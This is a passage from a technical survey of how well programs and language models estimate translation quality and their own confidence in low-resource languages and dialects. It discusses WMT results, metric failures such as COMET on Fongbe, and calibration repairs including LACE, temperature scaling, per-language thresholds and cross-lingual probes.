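| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 49% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% | 41% |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76% | 25% | 29% | 47% |
| Sentinel-src (reads only the source) | 76% | 18% | 8% | 26% |

The Arabic figures overstate how well the estimators work. Many of the weakest entries scored exactly 76%, including one that doesn't use the translation at all, so an estimator can probably get 76% by flagging everything. If so, about 61% of the translations were catastrophic, and Claude 4 barely improved on flagging them all. GEMBA-v2 did no better, although it had the highest overall score for Italian and Maasai. The organisers also used the human ratings to choose the best threshold for each estimator, so an application that had to set its threshold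 in advance would do worse.

These results are in effect a test of dialect. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and others mixed languages when writing Bhojpuri or wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. An Egyptian reader could probably understand the standard Arabic, so some of these failures are catastrophic only because the task asked for the dialect. But a company that promises a service in Egyptian Arabic would need to know about them. The second human rater noticed them far more reliably than any program did.

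Idioms may be even harder to judge. A translation judge that hasn't learned an idiom has the same problem GPT-4o had with the Korean and Turkish idioms, and may rate the literal version higher because it stays closer to the source.

### Is this translation free of errors?

The next competition, WMT26, took place in October 2026 and covered 21 language pairs, including English into Northern Sámi and into Ladin and Ligurian, two small languages of Italy. It added a task in which a program decides, without a reference translation, whether a translated passage is free of errors. This task is the closest thing to a yes-or-no claim that a translation is safe to use, and its stated aim is to find text that people can publish or read with no further human work. The correct answer is yes if annotators gave the translation at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors in it.

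Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a program that always answers no will usually be right in a language that machines translate badly. The organisers therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} .$$

$TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correct yes and no answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of wrong ones. The result is 1 for perfect answers and around 0 for guessing.

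In an invented set of 100 translations, 5 are free of errors. A program that labels every translation as flawed has 95% accuracy and an MCC of 0 (by convention, since the formula divides by zero). A program that approves 8 translations, 3 of them correctly, has an MCC of 0.44, even though the other 5 contain errors. Someone who relied on its approval would care more about its precision, the share of approved translations that are error-free (here 3 of 8), than about its MCC. The organisers planned to report precision as a secondary measure.

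The definition of an error is also strict enough to include problems of style and register, so the Fulfulde translation "Is it okay if your breath runs out?" would fail even though a nurse could use it. A test of whether a translation is safe to act on would need to separate clumsy wording from wrong meaning.

Garland and Berger had a more basic difficulty. They had no rated Northern Sámi translations to develop their system on, and neither of them speaks the language. So they took 2,000 Sámi passages from the training data, assumed that half were correct, and damaged the rest with random punctuation, missing or extra words, and pieces of the English source. They admit that this is nowhere near a real test set. Its main weakness is that random damage looks nothing like a fluent translation with the wrong meaning, so a program could do very well on it and still miss the errors that matter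 most.

They did handle the uncertainty about the threshold sensibly. The human rating method was new in 2026, and a threshold that worked on older ratings might not work on the new ones. They therefore chose a prompt whose results changed little when they moved the threshold, even if another prompt had a slightly higher peak. The organisers similarly warn against applying the 85-point threshold to scores from another source without checking it.

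FACET outputs yes when none of its three checks finds an error. Kim and colleagues had no human ratings to compare it with when they wrote their paper, but they published its rankings of the translation systems. On average, it ranked machine translations corrected by humans near the top and human translations written from scratch about 13th. Kim and colleagues suggest that it may rank polished text higher or penalise translations that depart from the structure of the source.

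FACET's ranking for English into Ladin is odder. It put GPT OSS 120B first and the human translation 15th, although GPT OSS 120B came 18th on average over all the language pairs. GPT OSS 120B might be excellent at Ladin, but it seems likelier that GPT-4.1 mini is too weak in Ladin to detect the errors. A preference for output from another OpenAI model can't fully explain the result, since the smaller GPT OSS 20B came 21st.

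*Hy-MT3*, a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), includes score prediction results from the organisers' findings. Over eight priority language pairs, including English into Northern Sámi, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.830 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.828 on a combined measure of agreement with human raters. CometKiwi scored 0.575, and chrF, which uses a reference translation, scored 0.746. So prompted language models did much better than CometKiwi, the older type of estimator. The average may still hide a poor result in Northern Sámi, because the other seven pairs have much more text.

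The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' findings with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". If that also holds for small languages, a community that can't afford to have a large company check its translations could run its own estimator and adapt it with its own ratings.

### A metric that got Fongbe backwards

Automatic scores can fail where readers most need them, as with Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2.3 million speakers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tested four models on translating 2,500 English sentences into Fongbe and Hausa, and scored the output with several automatic metrics, including chrF++ and COMET.

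| Translator | chrF++, Fongbe | COMET, Fongbe | chrF++, Hausa | COMET, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.6 | 0.356 | 38.5 | 0.584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6 | 0.365 | 40.4 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 9.0 | 0.375 | 38.4 | 0.587 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 | 0.432 | 20.7 | 0.450 |

In Fongbe, COMET ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of chrF++. Qwen scored best on COMET but worst on chrF++, BLEU and BERTScore, though not on TER, which counts the edits needed to reach the reference. In Hausa, Claude scored best on both COMET and chrF++, and Qwen was far behind.

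Adjovi and colleagues also asked three people per language to rate 50 sentences from each model except Qwen, which they left out because its automatic scores were so low. The raters ranked Gemini first in Fongbe, where COMET had ranked it last. A user who chose a Fongbe translator by its COMET score would have picked the system the raters scored lowest. Every system rated poorly in Fongbe, averaging between 1.0 and 2.2 out of 5, compared with 4.0 to 4.5 in Hausa.

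COMET's encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, was trained on 100 languages, including Hausa but not Fongbe. Adjovi and colleagues found that it represents almost all Fongbe sentences in nearly the same way, with a similarity above 0.99 where they would expect 0.5 to 0.7. This can't explain the reversal by itself, because they found the same in Hausa, where COMET's ranking made sense. Perhaps Qwen often wrote something other than Fongbe that the encoder handles better. Checking the language of Qwen's output would test that.

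The evidence has other limits. This version of COMET uses a reference translation, so the study doesn't test QE directly. We'd expect an estimator with a similar encoder and no reference to do no better, since it has even less information. The references came from the web, and some were corrupted or in the wrong language, including a "Fongbe" reference that was romanised Chinese. The human raters spoke Fongbe well but rated their own reading ability at only 3 out of 5, since few people learn to read it at school. The paper reports that automatic metrics and people agreed perfectly on the Fongbe ranking, but it ranked only three systems, so a random order would match one time in six.

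Scores can also depend on the script. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (2026) studies five Indian scripts and traces a bias in COMET to how its encoder splits text into tokens. It proposes a correction that puts scores for different scripts on a common scale, but the correction assumes that the translations are about equally good. If translations into one language are worse, the correction would remove a difference that users need to see.

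### Ratings from speakers of African languages

A more direct repair is to collect ratings in the languages that estimators handle badly. For *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 63,000 ratings of news translations in 13 African language pairs. The languages include Twi, Luo, Yoruba, Kikuyu and Wolof. Two native speakers per pair marked errors of meaning and scored each translation from 0 to 100. The translations came from six systems, so the data include good and bad versions of the same sentence. (For Ewe and Wolof they left out GPT-4o, because it had declined to translate more than half of the sentences.)

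Li and colleagues used these ratings to train two models: SSA-COMET, which uses a reference translation, and SSA-COMET-QE, which doesn't. Both start from an encoder adapted to African languages. They clearly beat AfriCOMET, their predecessor, with especially large gains in Twi, Luo and Yoruba. SSA-COMET agreed with human rankings more closely on average than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 did, and about as closely as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest language model in the test. The language models' prompts included a few rated examples.

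This shows that ratings from speakers can make a small program competitive with a much larger one. But the version compared with language models uses a reference, which the aid worker doesn't have, and the language models used as judges are from 2025. The team also removed some cases where human ratings and overlap with the reference disagreed strongly, such as translations that people liked but that shared few words with the reference. Some of those ratings were probably careless, but other cases may have been good translations with unusual wording, which are hard for a metric to score.

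The raters didn't always agree with each other either. The rank correlation between the two raters was 0.77 in Twi and 0.78 in Kikuyu, but only 0.25 in Igbo and 0.11 in Zulu, so Li and colleagues kept Igbo and Zulu out of the test set. Agreement may have been low in Zulu because its translations were among the better ones, and it's harder to rank two decent translations than to rank a nonsense translation below a decent one.

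The way the team prepared the scores also limits what they mean. The team adjusted each rater's scores to have the same average and spread, which corrects for some raters being stricter than others. But each rater worked on only one language, so the adjustment also removes differences between languages. An average Kikuyu translation gets about the same training score as an average Zulu one, although raters had given the Kikuyu translations much lower marks. SSA-COMET may therefore be very good at picking the best of several Kikuyu translations but fail to show when all of them are poor.

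Language models may already judge translations well in languages with a moderate amount of text. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated translations without a reference, and its ratings correlated with native speakers' ratings at 0.73 or more in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian, and above 0.86 in French and Indonesian. Giving it a reference made little difference. Khmer and Javanese have far more text available than Fongbe or Ladin, so this doesn't contradict the Fongbe result, but it suggests that the problem affects fewer languages than it did a few years ago.

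### Models that judge their own translations

The easiest way to get a quality score is to have the model grade its own translation, but it may miss its own misunderstandings. A model that misreads a Dinka word as "frog" will misread it again when it checks the translation. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) cites evidence that judging models also favour their own output and that of related models. The paper studies translation from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and uses language models to label 3,000 translations. It separately checks the GEMBA metric against 500 labels by the paper's authors, to see whether GEMBA predicts human judgments or only those of other models. Any study that uses one model to validate another needs a check like this.

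The scores in *Hy-MT3* show what such a bias could look like. The report's main translation score averages the ratings of two judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a Qwen model, and its second score comes from GPT-OSS 120B. The four translators in the table have the highest average main scores, and all of them reasoned before answering.

| Translator | DeepSeek and Qwen as judges | GPT-OSS as judge |
|---|---|---|
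| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.8 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek ranked first when it was one of the judges and last of the four when it wasn't. This is consistent with self-preference but doesn't prove it, because the two methods also use different instructions and the differences in the last column are tiny. The judges could also see reference translations, which should have limited any bias. A fairer test would change only the judge.

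Even when no system judges its own output, a metric can overrate some translation systems because their developers trained them to score highly on it. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that had probably been trained this way, COMET's agreement with human rankings of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770.

### Making the translator's probabilities track quality

A translator can also be trained so that its own probabilities reflect quality, which removes the need for a separate estimator when it translates. A developer has the model write several translations of a sentence, scores them with an estimator, and trains the model to give the better ones a higher probability. The model's confidence is then measured as the log-probability of the whole translation divided by its number of tokens, so that long sentences aren't penalised. Researchers call this training calibration, but it only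 makes the probabilities follow the order of quality and doesn't ensure that translations given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

UvA-MT, which entered WMT25 as both a translator and an estimator, used a version of Gemma 3 12B trained along these lines. It did poorly as an estimator, scoring 0.466 for ranking systems and 0.464 for passages, below CometKiwi on both. But most of the translations it scored were by other systems, and a model's probabilities might be a better guide to the quality of its own translations. The method also depends on the estimator used in training. An estimator that ranks bad Fongbe translations above good ones would train the translator to be most confident in its worst translations.

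Sentences with several good translations cause a different problem, because a model splits its probability among them. Suppose it gives "kids" and "children" a probability of 0.45 each. Either choice then appears less than 50% certain, even though the meaning is clear. One correction is to add the probabilities of all the leading candidates, which gives 0.9. This works well in languages the model handles well. But when the model barely understands the source, it might give 0.3 each to "masks", "tests" and "prayers", and the same correction would report 90% confidence despite the uncertainty about meaning. The correction therefore requires checking whether the candidates mean the same thing. For translation from Dinka into English, another model could do this without understanding Dinka, by comparing only the English words.

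Even a perfect correction for wording wouldn't reveal that a natural English sentence has little to do with the source. For this reason, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke wanted a separate detector for invented content in their October 2026 work on Sinhala.

### Giving a range instead of a single score

An estimator could be more honest by giving a range, such as "between 58 and 100", and making it wider when the score is less reliable. Conformal prediction is a general statistical method for doing this with any estimator. A researcher needs $n$ translations with both a score $s_i$ and a human rating $q_i$. The steps are to calculate each error, $r_i=|q_i-s_i|$, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position

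$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

If that error is $r_{(k)}$, the range for a new translation with score $s$ is $s\pm r_{(k)}$, which contains the human rating with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

With 99 rated translations and a target of 90%, the researcher takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 22 points, a score of 80 becomes a range of 58 to 100, or from a little below "good" to "perfect" on the WMT scale. A score of 40 becomes a range of 18 to 62, so a reader would have reason not to rely on the translation.

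The guarantee holds only if the new translation comes from the same kind of material as the rated ones, so it doesn't carry over from Hausa to Fongbe or from news to proverbs. It's also an average over all translations, so the 10% of failures could include most of the sentences about medicine. This simple version gives every translation a range of the same width. Researchers can make the width vary, but they then need another signal of which scores are unreliable, and an encoder that represents the language poorly may not provide one.

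A few hundred ratings are enough for a first attempt. *SSA-COMET* already has about 300 to 350 rated translations in each of nine languages, set aside for checking models during training. A new sample would be better because the team used these translations to develop the model. For this purpose, the ratings should keep their original 0-to-100 scale.

Disagreement between raters limits how narrow a useful range can be. In *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. The Hunyuan team's automatic judge varied by only 3.3 points over ten runs, but this shows how consistent one judge is, so it can't be compared directly with the spread among ten people. The judge picked the translation that experts preferred in just 60% of pairs. A range based on how much its scores vary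 would be narrow and often wrong, so the range has to be based on its errors against human ratings.

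## Experiments on why confidence fails and how to repair it

Quality estimation uses a second program because a model's own confidence is unreliable in many languages. Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the model or tried to repair its confidence directly.

### Training that raises confidence more than accuracy

After its first training, a language model only continues text. Developers then instruction-tune it by training it further on example requests and good replies, mostly in well-resourced languages. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested how this affects confidence in languages that the examples leave out. They gave three small open models multiple-choice exams before and after tuning them on public collections of examples. The table shows averages over an exam in 42 languages.

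| Model and tuning data | Accuracy, before and after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 32.6%, 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu 3 | 32.6%, 35.9% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 35.4%, 37.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu 3 | 35.4%, 39.1% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 43.1%, 43.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
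| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu 3 | 43.1%, 44.0% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.8% |

Tuning raised accuracy a little and calibration error in every case, though only Gemma's error became large. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, confidence rose but accuracy did not change. Results were less consistent on a harder exam in 29 languages, where Mistral's calibration error fell slightly after tuning and Gemma's accuracy rose from 14% to as much as 25%.

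Huang and colleagues point to theoretical work suggesting that tuning harms calibration by making a model's internal representations less varied. A simpler explanation may be that standard training rewards a model for putting all its probability on the answer in the example, so the model becomes more confident in general. It can then become more confident in Yoruba even if it hasn't become better at Yoruba.

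Label smoothing, their remedy, changes the training target. With $K$ possible answers and a smoothing rate $\beta$, the target probability for the right answer is

$$1-\beta+\frac{\beta}{K}$$

instead of 1, and each wrong answer gets $\beta/K$. With four options and the rate of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues used, the targets are 92.5% for the right answer and 2.5% for each of the others. This removed most of the added error on the 42-language exam, hardly changed accuracy, and needed no data in low-resource languages.

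But the study doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell whether smoothing helped the models separate right answers from wrong ones or just lowered their confidence in all answers. Huang and colleagues say they don't offer a complete solution. Du and colleagues also tried label smoothing, on their decision models, and report that it made confidence lag further behind accuracy outside English, by 1.8 points instead of 1.1. But they treat differences of less than one point as noise, and this one is 0.7. The two studies also measure different things, so smoothing could reduce overconfidence in every language and still leave Tamil worse off than English.

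Instruction tuning doesn't always leave a model overconfident outside English. Zhou and colleagues tested LLaMA3, Meta's own tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and its confidence in other languages averaged 34.5%, below its accuracy of 41.2%. Some of that underconfidence may come from the measurement. The largest of four probabilities that add up to 100% must be at least 25%, but the average in Chinese was 23.2%. Some of the probability must therefore have gone to tokens other than the four answer labels, so the model may have been unsure how to format its reply as well as which option was right. The Chinese result shouldn't count as evidence that LLaMA3 is overconfident in that language, because its accuracy there was at or below chance, and Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration figures in such cases. The Chinese ECE of 42% is also hard to reconcile with such low average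 confidence.

### Reading confidence from earlier layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA3. Each layer revises a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and the model converts the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token. Zhou and colleagues applied the same conversion to the earlier layers. If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and $W$ is the matrix that the model uses for its output, then

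$$\mathbf{p}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}_\ell),$$

where softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model's answer $\hat{y}$ still comes from the last layer. The confidence at layer $\ell$ is the probability that this layer gives to that answer, $[\mathbf{p}_\ell]_{\hat{y}}$.

LLaMA3's calibration in English improved through the last layer, but in most other languages it peaked after layer 24 and then got worse. All eight model families showed a similar pattern, and so did a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

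Earlier research found that the middle and later-middle layers represent meaning similarly across languages, and that the last layers turn that meaning into words in a particular language. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training mostly in English reshapes the last layers around English output, which makes confidence less reliable in other languages. This explanation fits the results but isn't established, and even Aya, a multilingual model, shows the same worsening in its last layers. Comparing the layers before and after instruction tuning, in models like those Huang and colleagues tuned, would test the explanation more directly.

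LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble) is a repair based on this finding. For each language, a developer uses labelled questions to find the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer, then averages their probabilities. The table shows the results on new questions from MMMLU, the human-translated exam.

| Source of confidence | LLaMA3, ECE | LLaMA3, AUROC | Aya, ECE | Aya, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
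| Last layer | 22.4% | 64.1% | 24.4% | 68.3% |
| Best single layer for all languages | 14.3% | 71.4% | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| LACE | 6.0% | 72.9% | 11.4% | 68.4% |

LACE helped LLaMA3 more than Aya. LLaMA3's confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the earlier layers held information that the last layer had lost. Aya's AUROC, which measures this ability, didn't change except on the Belebele reading test, where it fell by three points. For Aya, then, the method mainly brought average confidence closer to average accuracy.

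The method worked less well when LLaMA3 wrote its own answers. On maths problems, it cut the error outside English from 38.4% to 19.3%, but raised it in English from 14.8% to 18.1%. On open factual questions, the error outside English fell only from 25.7% to 21.1%.

LACE needs almost no extra computation, because the model calculates every layer anyway. But it requires access to those layers, which rules out most commercial models. It also requires labelled questions in each language, and Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 per language. With 500, the method picked nearly the same layers (an overlap of 0.88, where 1 is identical), but with 100 the overlap fell to 0.51. Using the wrong language's layers for a fifth of the questions did little harm, so the program that identifies the language needn't be perfect.

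### Rescaling confidence

Temperature scaling is older and simpler. It divides the model's scores $z_i$ for the options by a single number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. For example, $T=2$ changes probabilities of 90% and 10% to 75% and 25%. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The developer picks the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled questions.

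One temperature for all languages works only if the model makes the same kind of error in all of them. Aya is overconfident in every language, and a single temperature cut its ECE on the exam from 24.4% to 15.4%. LLaMA3's errors differ between languages, and a single temperature raised its ECE slightly, to 23.4%. Combining LACE with a separate temperature for each language lowered ECE to 4.3% for LLaMA3 and 4.9% for Aya. The study doesn't report what separate temperatures would have achieved on the last layer alone, so we can't tell how much of the final result depended on the earlier layers.

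Du and colleagues fitted separate temperatures to ordinary output probabilities, using 500 labelled items per language. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of their decision models fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English temperature in other languages overcorrected and left the models underconfident by 2.1 points. No single temperature helped the two models based on Qwen3.5.

Rescaling can bring a model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy in Tamil, but it does almost nothing to show which answers are wrong, no matter how much data is used. LLaMA3's AUROC was 64.05% both before and after temperature scaling.

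### Setting a threshold for each language

An application that accepts only answers above a confidence threshold can adjust the threshold instead of correcting the confidence scores. Du and colleagues found that a threshold giving 95% accuracy in English gives only 90% in Tamil. They then used labelled items to set a threshold for each language and tested it on other items. With 50 labelled items per language, 93.7% of accepted answers were right, compared with 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. The first 50 items provide roughly half of the benefit, and there is little reason to collect more than 200 for this purpose.

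The larger drawback is lower coverage, which falls from 80% to 60% of Tamil requests when the threshold restores 95% accuracy. For every 1,000 requests, the application avoids 50 errors but withholds 150 correct answers. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer could unlock a door or delete a file, but probably not if it would play the wrong song. Tamil speakers would have an assistant as reliable as the English one, but it would decline requests far more often.

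### Fine-tuning on more data

To test whether more training could fix the underlying weakness, Du and colleagues trained their own decision models in 81 runs, starting from three general models and varying the data. Training readily improved calibration. Before it, Gemma 4 was 2.8 points less accurate outside English but 0.2 points more confident. Afterwards, its confidence was also lower outside English, though not by enough to match the drop in accuracy, and its average ECE outside English fell from 17.1% to about 10%. Much of the improvement appeared even when all the training examples were in English.

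That seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that training harmed calibration, but the two studies used different training data. Huang and colleagues trained models on general requests and replies and then tested them on exams. Du and colleagues trained and tested theirs on the same kinds of decisions, which gives a model practice in estimating how often it is right on such questions.

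Accuracy was harder to repair. Qwen3.8 started 21.4 points less accurate in Tamil than in English. Training on 24,000 English items reduced the gap to 19.6 points. Replacing 2,000 of those items with Tamil ones reduced it to 13.9, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. Gemma 4 had a gap of only 3.9 points without any of this training. A developer serving Tamil speakers would therefore gain more by switching to a better model than by using any training that Du and colleagues tried.

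English data can also have side effects that don't show up on an English test. Adding English maths problems raised Qwen3.8's accuracy on Tamil maths from 56% to 84%. But adding English examples of judging whether a passage is relevant to a question cut accuracy on that task in Tamil from 94% to 67%, while the English score changed by less than 3 points.

### Reasoning in English

Unlike these repairs, having the model reason in English changes how it works through a question. In the study of 22 languages by Alfarano and colleagues, this closed the gap in uncertainty estimation between low- and high-resource languages. The researchers also compared nine ways of measuring uncertainty. Measures based on output probabilities worked best in smaller models, while asking the model how uncertain it was worked better in larger ones. Asking requires no access to the model's internals, which is convenient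 for developers who use large commercial models.

The researchers conclude that comprehension of low-resource languages is "largely intact" and that the weak point is generation. The claim about generation is plausible as it applies to uncertainty measures. A model that writes Swahili poorly may be uncertain about spelling and word choice, which adds noise to any measure based on its output. Writing in English removes that noise, but it could do so whether or not the model understood the question, so the result is weak evidence about comprehension.

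The multiple-choice format and the languages tested also make comprehension look better than it is. A model that understands half of a question can often rule out two of the four options, and models know all 22 languages at least in part. By contrast, models that turned Bodo silkworm recipes into mushroom dishes, or correctly defined one in sixteen Mainz dialect words, had clearly not understood the text.

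A better test of comprehension is to check whether a good English translation of the question helps the model. If the model understood the original, the translation shouldn't help much. Kang and Kim built a training method called LUAR around this comparison. For each maths problem, the model made eight attempts, four with a reference translation and four without. If the translation raised the share of right answers by at least 50 percentage points, they counted the problem as one the model didn't understand. They then trained the model to call a translation program in such cases, with a small bonus for useful calls and a small penalty for unnecessary ones.

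Across ten languages, the trained Qwen3-4B was 8.4 points more accurate than the same model after similar training without a translator, with especially large gains in low-resource languages. Reasoning models already tend to reason in English whatever the language of the question, so a translation mainly changes what the model reads. This suggests that poor comprehension was part of what limited accuracy for a model of this size. Larger models may well understand more, and Alfarano and colleagues' conclusion could be more accurate for them.

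Two other studies found limits to what switching to English can achieve, though both measured accuracy rather than confidence. *PluraMath* (2026) told open models to reason in English about maths problems in underrepresented languages and found no substantial, stable gain on average. *MultiNRC* (2025) translated the questions into English, which helped with maths but made a negligible difference on average to questions that depend on cultural knowledge. Translating a proverb into English, for example, may still leave the model without knowledge of when people say it.

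### Can a model tell when it needs a translation?

LUAR is also relevant here because the decision to call a translator is a kind of signal that the model hasn't understood. After training, the model rarely called the translator for high-resource languages and often called it for low-resource ones, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in the training data. The researchers scored each method on how well its calls matched the problems where a translation helped. LUAR scored 78% with Qwen3-4B and 70% with Qwen3-8B. Two methods that relied on prompts alone, one of which asked the model after it had solved the problem whether the original text had been understandable, scored between 46% and 54%. Guessing would score about 50% at best.

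That result is discouraging for anyone hoping to get an honest report just by asking. But the scoring may be a little unfair to the models. If a problem is too hard for the model in any language, a translation won't help, so it counts "I didn't understand this" as a mistake even when it is true.

LUAR also depends on a translator that handles the language better than the model does. Kang and Kim used GPT-4.1 to translate for a much smaller model, but there may be no better translator for Dinka or Kaman Mishmi. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) likewise translates only when calibrated confidence suggests that an answer is at risk, and it would face the same problem.

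### A confidence estimator trained on French

Labelled questions are hard to come by in many languages, so Kyriakou and colleagues tried to borrow them from a well-resourced one. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right. The probe takes a weighted average $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ of the model's layers and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\bar{\mathbf{h}} + b),$$

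where $\mathbf{v}$ and $b$ are what it learns and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They trained it only on French questions and then used it in five other languages. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on open factual questions.

| Language of the questions | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, probe trained in that language | ECE, French probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 82% | 82% | 12% |
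| Spanish | 82% | 83% | 20% |
| Russian | 80% | 79% | 16% |
| Polish | 73% | 82% | 24% |
| English | 70% | 78% | 22% |
| Japanese | 64% | 87% | 16% |

The French probe did well in Spanish and Russian but poorly in Japanese, so a model's internal signs of a wrong answer are partly the same across languages. The researchers say the probe ranks answers less well in languages more distant from French. But on the first set of questions it did worse in English than in Russian, and on a second set it scored between 72% and 75% in all five languages.

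Calibration depended more on the model's accuracy in each language. A probe trained where the model gets 27% of answers right will predict a similar rate elsewhere. On the second set, the model's accuracy in Russian was 22%, and the French probe's expected calibration error (ECE) in Russian reached 42%.

The probe's advantage over simpler methods was in calibration. The model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 57% to 72% in Spanish, Russian and Japanese. But on the factual questions, the average probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the probe in Spanish and Russian. It did much better than the probe in Japanese (81% against 64%).

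All six languages have plenty of text. Kyriakou and colleagues expect worse results in languages that are less like the training language or less common in the model's training data. The Japanese result gives some idea of how far performance could fall.

### Asking for feedback in several languages

*CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo et al., 2025) uses only prompts to decide when a model should abstain. The model answers a question and then judges its answer true or false three times. Next, it writes three pieces of feedback on the answer in each of several related languages, and judges the answer again with each piece. The method then measures how far the first verdicts are from an even split between true and false, and how far they are from the verdicts made with feedback in each language. If the first distance is at least as large as the second for every language, the method treats the first verdicts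 as settled and ignores the feedback. Otherwise, it takes a vote among all the verdicts made with feedback. With three feedback languages, this requires 21 extra requests per question.

The researchers count a decision as correct if the model keeps a right answer or withholds a wrong one. On a translated exam, GPT-4o made the correct decision 79% of the time in Chinese, Italian, Arabic and Indonesian, and 69% in Bengali, Telugu, Nepali and Kannada. Over all eight languages it scored 73.8%, compared with 72.5% under an earlier method that used all the feedback without checking its effect. The open model Aya-13B scored 54.5%. With ChatGPT, in the four lower-resource languages, asking the model for its confidence worked better than the feedback methods (59.6% against 55.5%).

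A model that gets 70% of its answers wrong could score 70% on this measure by never answering. The paper doesn't report the models' accuracy alongside these scores, so it is hard to tell how much the scores reflect judgement about when to answer. The self-checks also have the same weakness as GPT-4o's ratings of Korean and Turkish idioms. Feedback in another language helps only if the model knows something in that language that it missed in the first language.

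### Greek and French models that decline more

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) used maths problems to test whether adapting a model to a language makes it better at judging when to decline. There were 313 solvable problems and 1,102 made unsolvable by removing or contradicting information, all translated from English into French and Greek. The six models included Llama-Krikri, a Llama model adapted to Greek that Paraskevopoulos had helped to develop, and French-Alpaca, a Llama model adapted to French.

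Most models rarely said a problem was unsolvable when told only to solve it, but every model did so much more often when told that it could. The two adapted models rejected problems most often in the language they had been adapted to, where they caught more unsolvable problems but also rejected more solvable ones. The researchers conclude that adaptation lowered the threshold for rejecting a problem in that language. A community that adapts a model to its own language could therefore get one that seems more cautious but is no better at recognizing its limits.

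A probe of the models' internal activity could tell solvable maths problems from unsolvable ones, and a single probe for all the languages did as well as separate ones. As with the French probe, the models seem to represent this information in much the same way whatever the language, but what they wrote often didn't match it. Still, Greek has far more text than most languages, and noticing that a maths problem lacks a number is a different skill from noticing that one hasn't understood a sentence.

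### What each repair needs

| Repair | Labelled examples in the target language | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | None | Ability to train it |
| Separate temperature | About 500 | Probabilities of the options |
| Separate threshold | 50 to 200 | Any confidence score |
| LACE | 500 to 1,000 | Every layer |
| Fine-tuning | None for some gain in calibration, 2,000 or more to raise accuracy | Ability to train it |
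| Reasoning in English | None | Prompts, plus probabilities for small models |
| Learning to call a translator | None, if training in other languages carries over | Ability to train it, and a good translator |
| Probe trained on another language | None | Internal activity |
| Feedback in several languages | None | Prompts |

The only repairs available to someone using a commercial model in a language with no labelled data are reasoning in English and feedback in several languages. "None" in the table means that a developer can apply the repair without labelled examples, but checking whether it worked still requires some. A set of 50 to 200 questions, with answers checked by speakers of the language, would be enough to do this and to set a threshold.

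None of these studies reports the effect of a repair on dialect or figurative text. Zhou and colleagues did test LLaMA3 without any repair on Belebele, which includes several Arabic dialects. The model answered 80% of the questions correctly in Modern Standard Arabic, 70% in Egyptian, 65% in Levantine and 58% in Mesopotamian Arabic. Its AUROC was 74% in the standard variety and about 78% in all three dialects, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well in dialect. This is encouraging, but the passages are translations of the same informative texts, which differ from how people in Cairo write to each other.

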